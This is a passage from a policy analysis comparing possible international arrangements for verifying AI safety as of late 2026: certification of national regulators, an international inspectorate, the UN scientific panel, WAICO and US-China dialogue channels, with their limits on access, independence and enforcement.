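Countries often fail to enforce agreements because each hopes that another will take on the burden. To prevent this, the body could refuse to certify any country that had not written the trade bans into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one very large market left, others could follow one after another.

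This matters most for the United States. Members could easily ban imports that depended on a small country's AI, but if the United States lost its certificate, they would have to ban a large share of modern software and anything designed with it. FATF's record suggests they would not do so. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for knowing who really owns companies, but did not put it on its grey list or its black list.

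A certifier applying FATF's approach in late 2026 would have found faults almost everywhere. For example, the EU's testing facilities were unfinished, and China's filing standard left out severe dangers. The US government had not published its framework, so a certifier could not have judged its quality. A public report comparing these faults would be useful even if no trade penalty followed.

Trager and colleagues would exclude from certification systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect progress there to be slower. The EU's AI Act has much the same gap.

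### What governments had set up by December 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel does not cover military AI. Its members can examine published test results, but they have no right to test a model or see a developer's records. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

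China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is newer. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, according to TASS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization HQ to be located in Shanghai*, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI development beneficial, safe and equitable. These official accounts mention no power to inspect or to demand information. WAICO may acquire such powers later, but of the members Xinhua names, only China is home to a leading developer.

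After a summit in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the US government calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Comparing methods would be useful, because China's required tests concentrate on content and America's secret benchmark concentrates on cyber attacks. But exchanging methods would not by itself show either country the results of the other's tests.

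President Trump met Xi Jinping again that month, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so outsiders do not know its exact terms, and nobody has said how either side would check it. By early December, neither government appeared to have published results from a separate session of the dialogue.

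Plans for the incident channel are also vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest that governments might use it when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country, or when an accident shuts down a hospital.

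| Body | Can it inspect? | Can it demand disclosure? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | No, though members test models they can already get | No | Runs joint tests and publishes methods |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | Reviews existing research and reports yearly |
| WAICO | No announced power | No announced power | Promotes cooperation among members |
| US–China dialogue | No | No | Discusses risks and possibly testing methods |
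| US–China incident channel | No | No, each side decides what to report | Would carry warnings |

Existing treaty bodies lack the authority to verify AI safety. Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and deep knowledge of nerve agents. The OPCW published a report in March 2026 on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design. But it cannot make an AI company in San Francisco hand over its test results, even those on chemical weapons.

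### Judging the arrangements by the five conditions

The entries for the inspectorate and for certification describe bodies that work as their designers intend, which is generous to both, since neither exists.

| Condition | Institutes working together | International inspectorate | Certification of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever each member gets at home | A treaty right to enter sites, if the host respects it | The regulator's laws and records, but seldom the model |
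| Competence | Good, and members can cover many languages | Strong on compute, but would have to recruit AI experts | Needs fewer experts, because regulators do the testing |
| Independence | Each institute answers to its own government | Staff answer to no single state, though states sit on the board | Similar, but large markets have more influence |
| Freedom to report | Publishes methods and hides the models' names | Probably limited, as at the IAEA | Could publish a verdict on each country, as FATF does |
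| Consequences | None | A report to member governments, then whatever they agree | Loss of trade |

An international body would have the clear advantage of not answering to any one government. When officials in Washington told CAISI to stop publishing, its staff had nobody else to answer to. Those officials could not give the same order to an international inspector in The Hague, but they could still cut the inspectorate's budget or bar its staff from the country.

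An international AI inspectorate would probably have to promise the same confidentiality the IAEA does before any developer let it in, so it might be able to share its findings only with member governments. People who want to know whether a model on sale today is safe would probably learn more from several national institutes that are free to publish than from one such inspectorate.

Direct inspection is most valuable when a government may be hiding something. Certification relies on records kept by the national regulator, so a developer that deceives the regulator will usually deceive the certifier too. A government that wants to mislead the certifier also controls most of the evidence. But certification could help a lot with the more ordinary problem of a well-meaning government that regulates badly.

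### Vetoes, leaks and slow decisions

Great powers could stop an international body from acting. If an AI inspectorate referred violations to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can, either the United States or China could veto any action. Trager and colleagues think this problem is harder for AI than for nuclear power, because the five permanent members all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons but are competing with one another on AI. They still share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping small groups from using AI to threaten them.

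Automatic triggers would remove the need to vote on inspections, and trade bans would remove the need to vote on punishment, but neither would force a great power to join. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and an American refusal to sign matters more than a veto.

Countries with the most advanced AI companies worry that international inspections would leak secrets. Trager and colleagues report that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Leaving inspections to national regulators removes much of the danger, because foreigners never enter the laboratory. Setting international standards could still reveal secrets. If an American company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP ought to fall to 10<sup>24</sup>, but explaining the change to an international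 committee would reveal to China that the discovery existed.

The IAEA has faced a similar problem with intelligence about suspected weapons sites. It lets governments brief the director general and a few staff in private, and it punishes breaches of confidentiality. Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI body could do the same, or could adopt a government's recommended standard without hearing the technical reason for it. They admit that other members may be reluctant to follow an unexplained standard. The size of an efficiency gain is also less sensitive than the method behind it, and a regulator can often estimate it from a model's compute and test scores.

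The hardest objection to answer may be that an international body would be too slow, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. The treaty could include only the duty to test and let experts revise the tests. National regulators could also act while the international body deliberated. But setting up the body takes time as well. In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit. Governments have since held several AI summits, but no such body exists.

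### Who would work there, and who would be left out?

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes most staff leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people. Hiring 100 experts for an AI inspectorate at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about as much as the draft House bill implies for CAISI. Governments could afford that between them, but they might find it awkward to pay AI inspectors about ten times as much as nuclear inspectors.

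An international AI body would save money by borrowing testers from national institutes, much as countries have lent experts in aviation. After a 2016 aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan exposed a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. But an AI body that borrowed its testers would depend on a few rich countries, which could call them home.

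Poorer states have reason to fear any of these arrangements. Kenya helped with the joint test of agents but apparently ran no models itself. Under certification, a country without a regulator could lose access to export markets. If China were uncertified, a Kenyan company that used a free Chinese model to design its products might also be unable to sell them to member countries, even if Kenya had a perfect record.

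Trager and colleagues reply that the international body could monitor companies for any state that asked, which would save that state the cost of building its own agency, while the home government would still impose the penalties. They also suggest that the board could reserve seats for countries without frontier developers. These countries could not outvote the United States or China on everything, since the powerful states would then leave, but they would have some say in rules that affect them. China has understood the appeal of this. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the "Global South", and the UN secretary-general told its launch conference that every nation needs a seat at the table. Countries with a seat at WAICO can take part in its discussions, but they so far have no way to check a Chinese model.

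### What national governments would have to supply

Member governments could quickly provide most of what the network of institutes needs. They could pass laws that guarantee their institutes access to models and let them share test results across borders and name the models they have tested. The United States could take part in the joint tests. Without its help, the other nine members can still study open models and public products, but they often won't be able to test a closed American model until it is on sale.

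An international inspectorate would need a treaty, which the US Senate would have to approve by a two-thirds majority. Treaties bind states, so each member would have to pass laws requiring its companies to admit inspectors. Governments would also have to supply the electricity and chip records that trigger inspections. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough because, as War on the Rocks points out, developers could use chips and cloud services in other countries.

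Technology is a further obstacle because, as Shih and colleagues note, the methods for checking an agreement vary in maturity. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on verification tools for parties that distrust each other. They think this is worth doing even if nobody ever needs to slow AI development, because without such tools a government could not get an agreement quickly if it wanted one.

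Certification requires each country to have a regulator with legal powers, skilled staff and records it is willing to show. Smaller countries could pay the international body for much of this, but the United States and China would almost certainly insist on doing the work themselves.

Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. China has national guidelines on reporting, while the United States relies mainly on state laws. Until that changes, American officials could learn of an incident from a newspaper, as the European Commission did, and have nothing new to tell Beijing.
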